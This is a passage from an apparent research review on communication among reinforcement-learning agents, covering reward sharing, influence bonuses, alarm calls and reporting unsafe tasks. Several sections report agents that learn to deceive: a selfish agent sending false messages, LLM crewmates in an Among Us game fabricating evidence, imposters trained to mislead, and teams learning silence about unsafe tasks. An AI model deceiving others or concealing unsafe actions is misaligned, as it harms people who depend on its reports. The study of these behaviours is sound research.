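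In the first of three tasks, six agents explored a grid, and an agent earned a reward for each cell that nobody had visited before. The second task rewarded new cells only in the right-hand half of the grid. In the third, 16 agents had to reach separate goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives the average return of a team member, followed by that of the selfish agent:

| Task | Original team | Selfish agent silent | Selfish agent sending | Team retrained |
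|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Exploration of one half | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task, at the team's expense. To see what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. This showed that the selfish agent sent false messages, while the cooperative agents sent truthful ones. In the exploration tasks, the selfish agent misled the others about which ground the team had already covered. Its training ignored what happened to the others and did not reward it for deceiving or harming them.

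After retraining, the team recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent earned less than it had when silent. But the team had adapted to an agent whose habits it could learn, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case where both sides keep adapting. A differentiable channel also helped the selfish agent by letting the training procedure calculate how a small change in its message would alter the other agents' actions. An agent that learns only from its own reward would have to find such lies by trial and error.

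When the researchers put agents in separate areas, so that they no longer competed for the same cells, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to performance. Similarly, a sentinel would have no reason to raise false alarms if it did not gain food when the forager fled.

### Languages that never settle

Work since 2025 partly explains how agents with conflicting interests keep communicating. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analysed Crawford and Sobel's game with a sender that uses Q-learning. The sender keeps a running estimate of the reward that each message brings in each state, and mostly sends the message with the highest estimate. The listener has access to the sender's current strategy at every step and responds as well as possible, so it does not have to learn.

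They proved that when the sender's bias exceeds a small threshold, training does not settle on any of the game's equilibria. With the 21 states they used in simulations, the threshold is 0.025. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender grouped the highest states under one or more shared messages. It reported almost every lower state separately, but kept changing which message it used for each. A sender that wants a stronger response gains by using the message for the next state up, so each state's message gradually shifts upwards and the listener discounts what it receives. Eventually the sender stops using the message that once meant the lowest state, except by accident. The listener then treats that message as "no news", the sender starts using it for middling states, and the cycle continues.

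The meanings of the words keep changing, but the listener can follow them. On average, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues give a reason why informative communication can survive without a stable language, which may also be what happened on the circle. For a forager, "serious" this week would mean what "moderate" meant last week, which is harmless only if the forager keeps track of the change.

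When the sender had no bias, its messages started out meaningless but became informative. If the sender uses one message slightly more often in one state, the listener immediately responds to that message a little better, which raises the sender's reward in that state and leads it to use the message there more often. In 1,000 simulations that began with meaningless messages, the pair obtained 98.0% to 99.5% of the available benefit. They fell short of 100% because the sender's occasional random messages make the listener cautious, and the sender learns to exaggerate to compensate.

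The escape depends on a listener that notices small changes immediately, which an untrained forager does not do. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication could collapse into babbling if the listener is slower than the sender. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulates a sender and listener that both learn, and according to Calvano and colleagues, substantial information still passes between them.

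Results also depend on the training schedule. If the sender reduces its random experimentation very slowly, it nearly always learns full honesty when its interests coincide with the receiver's, but its own reward gets worse when their interests differ. A comparison of several reward structures under one schedule may therefore partly reflect how well that schedule suits each structure.

### Experiments that vary how much reward agents share

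The bias $b$ in the circle game is separate from the reward-sharing weight $s$. Because losses there grow in proportion to the angle, an agent that gives any extra weight to its own loss still wants the point exactly on its own target, so the two targets stay $b$ degrees apart until $s$ reaches 1. Sharing does affect whether the sender prefers to inform the listener or leave it ignorant. If the listener hits its own target, the sender's training loss is $(1 - s/2)\,b$, compared with 90 if the listener knows nothing. When $b$ is 120 degrees, informing the listener becomes worthwhile once $s$ exceeds 0.5. The sender would still gain by misleading the listener towards the sender's target, so in a game like this, sharing reward can remove the motive for silence well before it removes the motive for lying.

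Willis and colleagues varied the weight itself in games without messages. They trained seven agents selfishly, then raised the amount of reward the agents shared in steps, with five training runs. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only while some remain in a patch, and selfish agents strip the patches bare. The group's total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward (a weight $s$ of about 0.78) and 540 when each kept 29% (about 0.82). In Clean Up, where agents must leave the apples to clean the river, the group did best at a weight of about 0.88.

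The formula for costly warnings can help interpret these thresholds, although no agent was warning anyone. At the threshold weights, an act becomes worthwhile if the other agents' combined gain is 2.5 to 3 times the reward the agent gives up in Commons Harvest, or 2 to 2.5 times that reward in Clean Up. The thresholds were somewhat lower for agents that started training without having met others, and so had not yet learned selfish habits, but these agents became cooperative more slowly.

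In one recorded run of Clean Up, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared reward, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. It gave up its own reward because it received part of everyone else's. Unlike cleaning, which works even if no one notices it, a warning is useless until a listener has learned what it means.

In the mushroom game, an agent can eat a mushroom that feeds only the others, which seems closer to a pure warning. Sharing reward slightly worsened the group's results there. The game also has green mushrooms, which give a reward of 2 divided among all five agents, and eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow. An agent that eats green ones therefore benefits later, when others eat the new growth. Selfish agents learned this if the group grew gradually during training, but not if all five started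 together. A selfish sentinel could miss a delayed benefit of warning in the same way.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents adjustable weights on their own and others' rewards, and a preference for fairness, to help them overcome social dilemmas. *Learning in public goods games*, by Orzan, Acar and colleagues, combines learned communication with cooperative, mixed and competitive incentives. Jha and colleagues measured both success and messages, but the only reward structures they compared were fully shared and individual.

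*The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) includes a penalty for sending messages. A sender sometimes has a need, loses reward when it signals that need, and loses more if the need goes unmet. The responder loses reward for each trip it makes, and both agents earn a reward when it meets a real need. Because the sender is calling for help for itself, under individual reward it gains from signalling whenever the responder comes and the reward plus the avoided loss exceed the signalling penalty. The game therefore cannot show whether an agent would give up reward to help another.

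No study appears to have trained agents at several reward-sharing weights and measured how much they told one another about a threat when telling lowered the sender's payoff.

### From free messages to alarm calls

In the experiments with messages (the fruit game, the circle and the exploration tasks), the sender has a stake in what the listener does next. It can tell the truth, mislead the listener or say nothing useful, and none of these carries a larger direct penalty than the others, so the experiments test whether the sender is truthful. The hawk example differs when the hawk threatens only the forager and the sentinel gains nothing if the forager flees or survives. The two agents' interests then do not conflict over what the forager should do, but calling lowers the sentinel's own payoff.

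For the same reason, low conflict on the circle is a poor guide to how a selfish sentinel would behave. At $b = 0$, a selfish sender communicates because a well-informed listener cuts the sender's loss from 90 to 0. A sentinel on individual reward has no such gain. Its interests neither clash nor coincide with the forager's, so even a small penalty for calling should keep it silent.

If messages carried a penalty, the circle game would measure the sender's private gain from being heard, not how sharing reward affects whether it sends warnings despite the penalty. At 60 degrees, a fully informed listener leaves the sender 30 better off, so even a selfish sender should accept a penalty of up to 30 to inform the listener.

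The results about lying apply more directly to warnings. If a sentinel competes with the forager for food, the selfish explorer's false messages are a fair model of false alarms, and the retrained team is a fair model of foragers that learn to discount them. Discounting harms a forager more than an explorer, though, because the forager will also miss true alarms.

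## Rewarding agents for influencing one another

When agents are rewarded individually, a sentinel that gains nothing from the forager's survival has no reason to make a call that lowers its own payoff. The sentinel could instead be given a share of the forager's payoff, or be rewarded for changing what the forager does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed the second kind of reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as a bonus added to an agent's own payoff. The sentinel does not need to know the forager's payoff, and it earns the bonus when the forager reacts, even if the benefit comes much later.

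### How the bonus is calculated

Agent $i$'s training reward becomes

$$r_i = \alpha\,p_i + \beta f_i$$

where $p_i$ is its own payoff, $f_i$ is its influence, and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To find the influence of a message $m$, the training program works out how the listener would have acted after each message $m'$ that the sender might have sent instead, with everything else unchanged. It averages those action probabilities, giving likelier messages more weight. Influence is the divergence between the listener's probabilities after the actual message and that average:

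$$f = \sum_a \pi(a\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a\mid m)}{\bar\pi(a)}, \qquad \bar\pi(a)=\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a\mid m')$$

If there are several listeners, the program adds up their divergences.

Suppose a hawk is present one time in ten and the sentinel calls only then. The forager flees 90% of the time after a call and 10% of the time after silence, so on average it flees 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The influence of a call is

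$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.18} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.82} \approx 2.09 - 0.30 = 1.79 \text{ bits}$$

| Sentinel's message | Forager flees | Forager keeps feeding | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 90% | 10% | 1.79 bits |
| Silence | 10% | 90% | 0.04 bits |
| Average over all moments | 18% | 82% | 0.21 bits |

Calls are rarer than silence, so a call moves the forager further from its usual behaviour and has more influence. The average influence, 0.21 bits, is the mutual information between the sentinel's messages and the forager's actions, which the causal influence measure of Lowe and colleagues also captures.

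The weights $p(m')$ strongly affect the bonus for warnings. Jaques and colleagues write them as probabilities given what the *listener* observes. The forager cannot see the hawk, so for it a call has a probability of 10%. A program that used the sentinel's own policy instead would give a perfectly reliable sentinel no bonus, for the same reason that its causal influence was 0 earlier. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) avoids this problem with a variant that compares the listener's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after no message. In the example, a call then scores 2.54 bits however often the sentinel calls.

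### Three experiments with apples

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, versions of the river-cleaning and apple-harvesting games that Willis and colleagues used.

In the first experiment, agents could not send messages. Some agents, the influencers, acted first and earned a bonus for changing what the others did next. The researchers compared the influencers with agents trained on their own payoffs alone, and with agents that could also see one another's actions but earned no bonus. Seeing others' actions raised the group's total reward, and the bonus eventually raised it further in both games.

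In a recorded game of Cleanup, the one influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent could not see, its movement showed that agent where to go. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown. Any agent's movement towards an apple is a cue, but this influencer's stillness at other times made the cue much easier to read. Because the bonus rewarded the influencer's effect on others, its movement had become a signal in Smaldino's sense.

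In the best-scoring Cleanup set-up, the influenced agents earned a bonus too, for being influenced. They may have followed the influencer partly for that bonus, and not only because it led them to apples.

The second experiment removed that bonus and added a communication channel. At each step, every agent sent one of a handful of symbols, which the others received a step later. The part of the network that chose actions trained on the agent's own payoff, and the part that chose symbols trained on that payoff plus a reward for influence. The comparison agents were a proper selfish baseline because they had the same channel but trained both parts on their own payoffs. Agents rewarded for influence learned faster and earned more for most of training.

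In Cleanup, the best set-up trained the sender's messages on influence alone, giving the sender's own payoff a weight of $\alpha = 0$. In Harvest, the best weights were 1 for payoff and about 4.8 for influence.

Influence was sporadic, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of time steps. In those steps, the listener's next action depended strongly on the symbol it had received, whereas selfish agents' symbols had almost no relation to what listeners did. The influencers' symbols also matched their own actions more consistently than the selfish agents' symbols did. Lowe and colleagues found that shared hidden layers alone can produce such consistency, but the selfish agents had the same design, so the layers do not explain the difference.

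In the first two experiments, the training program needed access to the listener's network to calculate influence. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its own influence from those predictions. It earned the bonus only for influencing agents it could see, because it predicted their actions more accurately. Agents that learned to make the same predictions but earned no bonus did better than the plain baseline but worse than the influencers.

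The groups' total rewards at the end of training were:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal payoffs | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat selfish training, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The explicit channel did no better than influence through actions. These results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five training runs each. The researchers also left out runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because one fewer harvester raises the total.

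Jaques and colleagues also compared the bonus with reward sharing. They trained agents on their own payoff plus a multiple of everyone else's. The best multiple was 0.85, which is equivalent to a reward-sharing weight $s$ of about 0.97 in a group of five. The group's total payoff rose, but it was split unequally. In Cleanup, whenever the total exceeded 20, at least one agent ended up with a payoff of zero or below.

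These experiments did not test warnings. The games contain one danger, a beam that takes 50 points of reward from any agent it hits, but the analysis of messages covered the senders' own actions, not the beam. Agents also lost no reward by sending symbols.

### Does influence have to inform?

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions could influence others by getting in their way, but argue that messages are different. A listener doesn't have to react to a message, and its actions are trained only on its own payoff. It should therefore learn to react only if the message helps it earn more, so a sender rewarded for influence has to provide useful information.

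Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, agents that were influenced more by messages also earned more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, although the Harvest correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward. The correlations could also arise because some settings produce better-trained networks, which might both react more to messages and pick more apples. Scrambling the symbols after training would show whether the messages themselves raised the listeners' rewards.

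The argument is strongest when the same agents meet repeatedly and the listener can easily check which messages were true. An agent that walks towards a promised apple soon sees whether it is there. If it is not, the agent learns to ignore the symbol that signalled it, and the sender loses influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold in one-off encounters, where a liar has no future influence to lose.

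Hawk alarms are harder to check because the forager cannot see the hawk. It reacts to true and false alarms in the same way, so either earns the sentinel 1.79 bits. Lying can stop benefiting the sentinel only if the forager later distrusts its alarms. But a forager that flees loses 1 unit of food whether or not there was a hawk, so it cannot tell from its reward which alarms were false. It can learn that only by sometimes staying after an alarm, which risks the larger loss that alarms are supposed to prevent.

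Even a forager that knows exactly how often the sentinel lies may do best to flee at every call. In the earlier example of false alarms, fleeing loses the forager 1 and staying when there is a hawk loses it 5, so it should flee whenever the chance of a hawk is above 20%. If a hawk is present 10% of the time, and the sentinel calls at every hawk and in a third of safe moments, it calls 40% of the time and one call in four is true. The forager should therefore flee when it hears a call, since the chance of a hawk is then 25%.

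| Sentinel | True alarms, as a share of calls | Average influence reward | Forager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only at hawks | 100% | 0.21 bits | 0.23 |
| Also calls in a third of safe moments | 25% | 0.51 bits | 0.47 |
| Calls, but the forager ignores it and keeps feeding | – | 0 | 0.50 |

The false alarms more than double the sentinel's bonus. The claim that influential messages must help the listener still holds, but the forager is only 0.03 better off than if it ignored every call, compared with 0.27 when the sentinel was honest. The argument guarantees only that listening is no worse than not listening, not that most alarms are true.

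A cost of calling brings in a further problem. If a call lowers the sentinel's own payoff by $c$, calling raises its training reward when

$$\beta\,(f_{\text{call}} - f_{\text{silence}}) > \alpha c$$

In the honest case the difference in influence is 1.75 bits, so with $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ the sentinel learns to call if $\beta$ is above 0.57. This threshold does not depend on the forager's potential loss $L$, so if the bonus is too small, the sentinel stays silent even when the forager stands to lose 100. If $\alpha = 0$, as in the best version of Cleanup, the sentinel ignores $c$ and would give up 10 to save the forager 5. Under the influence reward, the sentinel weighs $c$ against the size of the forager's reaction rather than against the loss the call prevents, as it would under reward sharing.

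A penalty can still limit false alarms, though not eliminate them, because the bonus for each call shrinks as calls become more common. For a sentinel that already calls 40% of the time, another call adds only 0.37 bits more than silence, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 2.7 to outweigh a penalty of 1. With a $\beta$ between those two values, the sentinel would still gain from some false alarms, but its rate of calling would settle below 40% if the forager kept reacting in the same way.

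Jaques and colleagues included one small test of whether an agent would give up reward to help another. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Opening the box took time that the agent could have spent eating. Once trained, agents without the influence bonus never opened the box, while agents with the bonus opened it in 88% of episodes. This shows that the bonus can outweigh a small loss to the agent that earns it. However, the trapped agent did not have to understand or believe anything, and the most influential act in this game happened to help the other agent.

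### When influence does harm

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that an agent earns the influence reward whether or not its effect benefits itself or the agents it influences. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a team of predators chasing prey. A predator can help the team by giving way so that a teammate reaches a better position several steps later, but this has little immediate influence. Cutting across the teammate's path has a lot of influence and spoils the hunt.

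Their method predicts how teammates' positions and other features would have differed over several steps if the agent had acted otherwise. It then multiplies this effect by a number between 0 and 1, which is larger when the team's prospects have just improved. Its average final performance was 26.9% better than leading earlier methods in simple simulated-particle tasks and 10.1% better in StarCraft. A false alarm that drives the forager off its food would usually earn less under this rule, because it hurts the team. But the rule requires a team reward, so the designer still has to know the forager's payoff. And since every agent gets the same multiplier at a given moment, a sentinel could still gain from a false alarm that coincided with another agent's success.

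Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, likewise favour influence that helps teammates reach their targets. In a task where two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall together, their method scored 147 on average, compared with 87 for the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. In another, where the agents had to open doors and meet in one room, their method succeeded 68% of the time and that of Jaques and colleagues 25%. But Fayad and Ibrahim also rewarded agents for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions, so helpful influence may account for only part of the gap.

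Two attempts to use intrinsic rewards in the original games gave less encouraging results. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, trained groups of five agents with several methods, tuning the settings for each. In Cleanup, the influence reward did only marginally better than purely selfish training, and about as well as a curiosity reward, which agents earned for reaching situations they could not predict. Groups whose agents took one another's payoffs into account did far better. In Harvest, most methods performed about equally well.

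Xiang and colleagues deliberately kept this comparison short, with at most a million steps of training. Jaques and colleagues, in their first experiment, took between 20 million and 350 million steps just to bring the influence bonus to full strength. The comparison therefore shows that the bonus does not work quickly, but it might have done better with more training. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with a reward for having control over what happens. It found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in either game, but it used a different learning algorithm from Jaques and colleagues and did not tune the settings.

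Some evidence from tasks with hazards is more favourable. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains messages partly for their influence on the agent that receives them. Without the influence term, agents needed almost twice as much experience in new environments to do as well, and they ended up doing markedly worse in a task with lava and another with moving obstacles. This shows that influence can help when messages concern a dangerous environment, but the comparison did not examine what happens when sending a message disadvantages the sender.

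### Rewarding accurate influence

False alarms influence listeners too, so a designer can reward a sender only for moving listeners towards the truth. Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a text version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks while a fifth player, the imposter, secretly tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and then vote to eject a player. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject the imposter.

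Before the discussion and after every message, the program polls each living crewmate on whom it would vote for. If $B$ is the sum of the probabilities that they give to the true imposter, a crewmate's reward for speaking is

$$B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose a listener is equally suspicious of two players. The speaker gets a reward of 0.4 for a message that makes the listener 90% sure that the real imposter is the imposter, and −0.4 for one that makes it 90% sure that the innocent player is. If the listener's average suspicion of each player is also 50%, the influence reward would be 0.53 bits for either message.

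The equivalent in the hawk example would be to reward a sentinel for moving the forager's estimate of whether there is a hawk closer to the truth. A false alarm would then reduce the sentinel's reward even if the forager could never have found out it was false, which removes the weakness in Jaques and colleagues' argument. The designer has to know during training whether there is a hawk, which is easy in a simulation. In Among Us, $B$ also includes the speaker's own estimate, so a crewmate could get a little reward by persuading itself.

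The crewmates were small language models with 1.5 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues combined three kinds of training: reinforcement learning on the game's outcome and completed tasks, direct practice at identifying the imposter from what a crewmate had seen and heard (listening), and the reward for speaking. Adding them one at a time gave these results in the standard game:

| Crewmates' training | Result |
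|---|---|
| None | Won less than 20% of games |
| Game reward | Much better, but voted almost at random |
| Game reward and listening | Large further improvement |
| Game reward, listening and speaking | Slightly better again, with twice the win rate of game reward alone |

Most of the benefit of better discussions came from training the listeners. Language models can already form sentences, and these crewmates often shared their suspicions even without a reward. Agents that start with meaningless symbols can do neither at first, so a speaking reward might matter more for them. When Sarkar and colleagues let the imposters adapt to the crewmates over several rounds of training, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

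These messages concern a real threat, but crewmates faced no penalty for speaking, and they all won or lost together. The experiment did not include crewmates that cared only about their own survival, so it cannot show whether a reward for accuracy would make selfish agents speak up.

Agents rewarded for influencing listeners toward the truth may still send false messages. Crewmates often made up evidence against the imposter, because the reward depended on whether listeners reached the right conclusion, not on whether the message was true. A sentinel with this reward might report three hawks when there was one, if that made the forager surer of the danger. Sarkar and colleagues also trained the imposters with the sign of this reward reversed, so that they earned more by leading crewmates away from the truth. The imposters learned to accuse others in return.

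Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested several games of this kind in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* and confirmed that rewarding only wins and losses trains models poorly. In Werewolf, where villagers look for hidden wolves, the trained model's average reward peaked at 0.88 but finished at 0.38. Rewarding specific skills worked better. In Avalon, a similar game, one model's accuracy at identifying which side each player was on rose from about 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes, but this depended more on rewarding exactly the intended effect.

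Rewarding accuracy does not keep messages short, either. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), a speaker's reward is the probability that a listener assigns to the correct answer to a spatial question. Speakers had a limit on message length but no firm penalty for exceeding it, and four of the eight versions far exceeded it. If calling has a downside for the sentinel, a designer who wants it to call only when the benefit outweighs that downside must include the downside in the reward.

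Sarkar and colleagues also ran into the opposite problem, in which some teams learned to say nothing during discussions when all the crewmates trained at once. Only the imposter spoke, so the crewmates voted out whoever had spoken. This won almost every game at first but would have failed against an imposter that knew to keep quiet. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed during training, so the others could not rely on everyone being silent.

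## Why agents with a shared reward can stay silent

Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates that all won or lost together, yet some teams learned to say nothing. Sharing a reward removes the motive to mislead a teammate, but it does not ensure that anyone speaks. Sometimes warnings would raise the team's reward, but the agents never discover this during training. In other cases, the team gets more reward when everyone keeps quiet, so the agents learn to stay silent.

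### Nobody speaks because nobody listens

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues point out that a useful message earns its sender a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise the sender becomes less likely to send it again, which can lead to a babbling equilibrium.

In one experiment, agents had to solve a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can leave information only by setting a light switch. All the agents earned 1 if one of them correctly announced that everyone had visited, and lost 1 if the announcement was wrong. Three agents with separate networks learned the best strategy by trial and error, but four did no better than agents that could not communicate.

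Some pairs of agents with a shared reward can stay stuck in this kind of silence. Eccles and colleagues explain that if the listener has a single best action without messages, messages that are close to random should not change it. Silence is not always stable, however, since the sender that Calvano and colleagues analysed escaped from meaningless messages when it had the same interests as its listener.

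In the earlier example of false alarms, a hawk is present 10% of the time, and the forager should flee only if the chance of a hawk is above 20%. To raise the chance that far, the sentinel must be more than 2.25 times as likely to call when there is a hawk as when there is none. If it calls at 50% of hawks and in 30% of safe moments, a call raises the chance only to about 16%. The forager still does best to keep feeding, so the sentinel gets no reward for becoming more informative. Training often includes a small bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, and Eccles and colleagues note that this pushes the sender's messages back towards randomness.

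Part of the problem is that the forager can only flee or stay. In the game that Calvano and colleagues analysed, the listener could choose any response on a continuous scale. A forager that could edge slightly closer to cover might react to a rise from 10% to 16%, but one that can only flee or stay will not. Evolution can also leave agents communicating less well than they could. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) cites results showing that this can happen in stable states of *replicator dynamics*, a standard model in which more successful strategies become more common.

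### When speaking or listening has a cost

Agents find it harder to break this kind of silence when communicating lowers their reward. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, by Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, describes a game in which a speaker sees which of two equally likely states holds and can say X, say Y or stay silent. A listener chooses whether to listen, then guesses the state. Both agents earn 1 for a correct guess and lose 1 for a wrong one. Speaking also lowers the speaker's reward, and listening lowers the listener's.

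Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the speaker says X in the first and second states, and let $q_X$ and $q_Y$ be the probabilities that the listener guesses the first state after hearing X and Y. When one speaks and the other listens, each expects to earn, before costs,

$$(p_1 - p_2)(q_X - q_Y)$$

The product of the two differences is 1 if the agents have a perfect code. At the start of training, all four probabilities lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so the product was at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The listener also listened only 75% of the time, which reduced the speaker's expected gain to at most 0.03. Any larger penalty for speaking therefore outweighed the gain at first, even though speaking would have been worthwhile at a penalty of 0.9 once the pair understood each other. Both agents then tend to stop communicating before they have developed a code.

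In simulations, pairs that did not model each other succeeded less often as the penalty for communicating rose. Most pairs that could observe each other's rewards and work out each other's best response succeeded even when the penalty was high. But when both agents tried to reason two steps ahead, only about half of the pairs succeeded. In this game, each agent's penalty came out of its own reward. Sharing the penalties would not solve the problem, because a message that nobody understands would still lower the shared reward.

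Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, found the same effect with neural networks. A speaker that could see a whole maze sent symbols to a listener that had to reach a goal, and both received a reward of 1 if the listener reached it in time. When speakers received a fixed penalty of 0.01 to 0.1 for each message, they sent few messages early in training, and few pairs learned to solve the task reliably.

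Starting the message penalty at zero and raising it later avoided this. Pairs then learned roughly as reliably as those that never faced a penalty, though they sent nearly as many messages. A sentinel trained this way might keep giving true alarms after they were penalized, but it might also keep making unnecessary calls. If agents in an experiment face a penalty from the first step and end up silent, the cause may be the early penalty and not how they share reward.

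In another version, the listener had to stand still for one step to request a message, and this did not hinder learning. Listeners that could see a little of the maze learned to ask about twice per episode, mostly at the two junctions where they had to choose a direction. An untrained listener moves more or less at random, so it probably loses little by standing still, which may be why this requirement did less harm early on.

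### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues tried to break the deadlock with two additions to the training objective, which they call biases. One, the bias for positive signalling, favours a speaker whose messages vary overall and depend on what it has observed. Directly maximising the mutual information between messages and observations gave poor results, so they instead rewarded overall variety and kept the randomness of the speaker's message in any given situation near a target, typically half the maximum possible.

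The bias for positive listening encourages the listener to act differently because of the messages. The training program runs the listener's network a second time with zeros in place of the messages, and trains the network to predict the listener's usual behaviour from that input. The bias rewards the difference between the listener's action probabilities with and without the messages.

Neither bias specifies what a message should mean, and most ways of satisfying them do not help with the task. The biases are meant to get one agent to use the channel in some way, so that the other has something to learn from.

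The researchers tested them on two tasks, with 50 training runs per condition. In the first, two agents each saw a handwritten digit. The speaker sent the listener one of 20 symbols, and both earned a reward of 1 if the listener named the sum of the digits. Without communication they could average only 0.1, and a run counted as successful if it averaged more than 0.2. The second task, Treasure Hunt, had four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure easily but never reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. Both earned a reward of 1 whenever the second agent collected the treasure, which then reappeared in a random tunnel. A run counted as successful if it scored more than 13, the best result from 50 runs without a communication channel.

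| Bias | Successful runs, digits | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

All of these agents shared their reward fully and could send messages without penalty, so the failures in the first row come from learning, not incentives. The order in which the agents learned supports this explanation. In the digit task, a bias on the listener first increased how much the *speaker* could gain from the channel, and the listener's potential gain then rose. A bias on the speaker had the opposite effect.

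Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, as Jaques and colleagues had done. This produced no successful runs in the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. A speaker cannot influence a listener that ignores it. Even if the listener responds, the same symbol may influence it most whatever the speaker sees, in which case the reward does not encourage informative messages.

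Agents trained with the biases could still learn a poor code. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the speaker reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. The partner relied on these reports, since it reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101 when the researchers replaced all messages with the tunnel's symbol. A sentinel could similarly learn an alarm for hawks but never one for snakes.

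The signalling bias favours using every symbol equally often, so it would push a sentinel that can only call or stay silent towards calling half of the time, even if hawks appear 10% of the time. If calls carry a penalty, the designer would probably need to weaken the bias once the forager had learned to respond.

### A team that earns more by keeping quiet

In the cases so far, communicating would have raised the team's reward. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) considers a team whose reward is higher if nobody speaks up. The team earns a benefit for each task it completes, whether or not the task is safe. Each task has several witnesses, any of whom can report. A report stops every task that the reporter witnesses, so everyone, including the reporter, loses the benefit of those tasks.

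This reward omits the harm that an unsafe task does. In the hawk example, the equivalent would be a sentinel whose call saves an animal outside the team. The sentinel is penalized for calling and the team gains nothing, so calling lowers the sentinel's training reward at every reward-sharing weight. Better exploration or a bias for signalling would not solve this problem, because silence yields a higher reward. The agents also do not need to agree on a code, because a report stops the task whether or not anyone understands it.

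The designer can discourage silence by auditing agents at random and deducting a penalty from the team's reward for each audited agent that stayed silent about an unsafe task. If the expected penalty is high enough, the team gets the most reward when every agent reports. But a team that has already learned to stay silent may still not learn to report.

### Reporting is best, but training moves away from it

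Suppose that each task has $k$ witnesses and that all agents use one policy. Each is then silent with the same probability $p$, and each makes its own random draw. A task goes ahead only if all $k$ witnesses are silent, which has probability $p^k$. If $B$ is the total benefit of the tasks and $D$ is the total expected cost of silence when everyone is silent, the team's expected reward is

$$J(p) = Bp^k - Dp$$

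Take one unsafe task with a benefit of 1 and four witnesses, each of which faces an expected fine of 0.375 for silence. Then $B = 1$, $D = 1.5$ and $k = 4$:

| Probability of silence, $p$ | Expected benefit, $p^4$ | Expected fines, $1.5p$ | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

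The team does best when everyone always reports. But policy-gradient training changes $p$ a little at a time, in whichever direction raises the reward from where it is now. The slope of the reward is $4p^3 - 1.5$, which is zero at

$$p_* = \left(\frac{1.5}{4}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.72$$

Below 0.72, training moves towards reporting. Above 0.72, it moves towards silence, even though silence leaves the team 0.5 worse off than reporting would.

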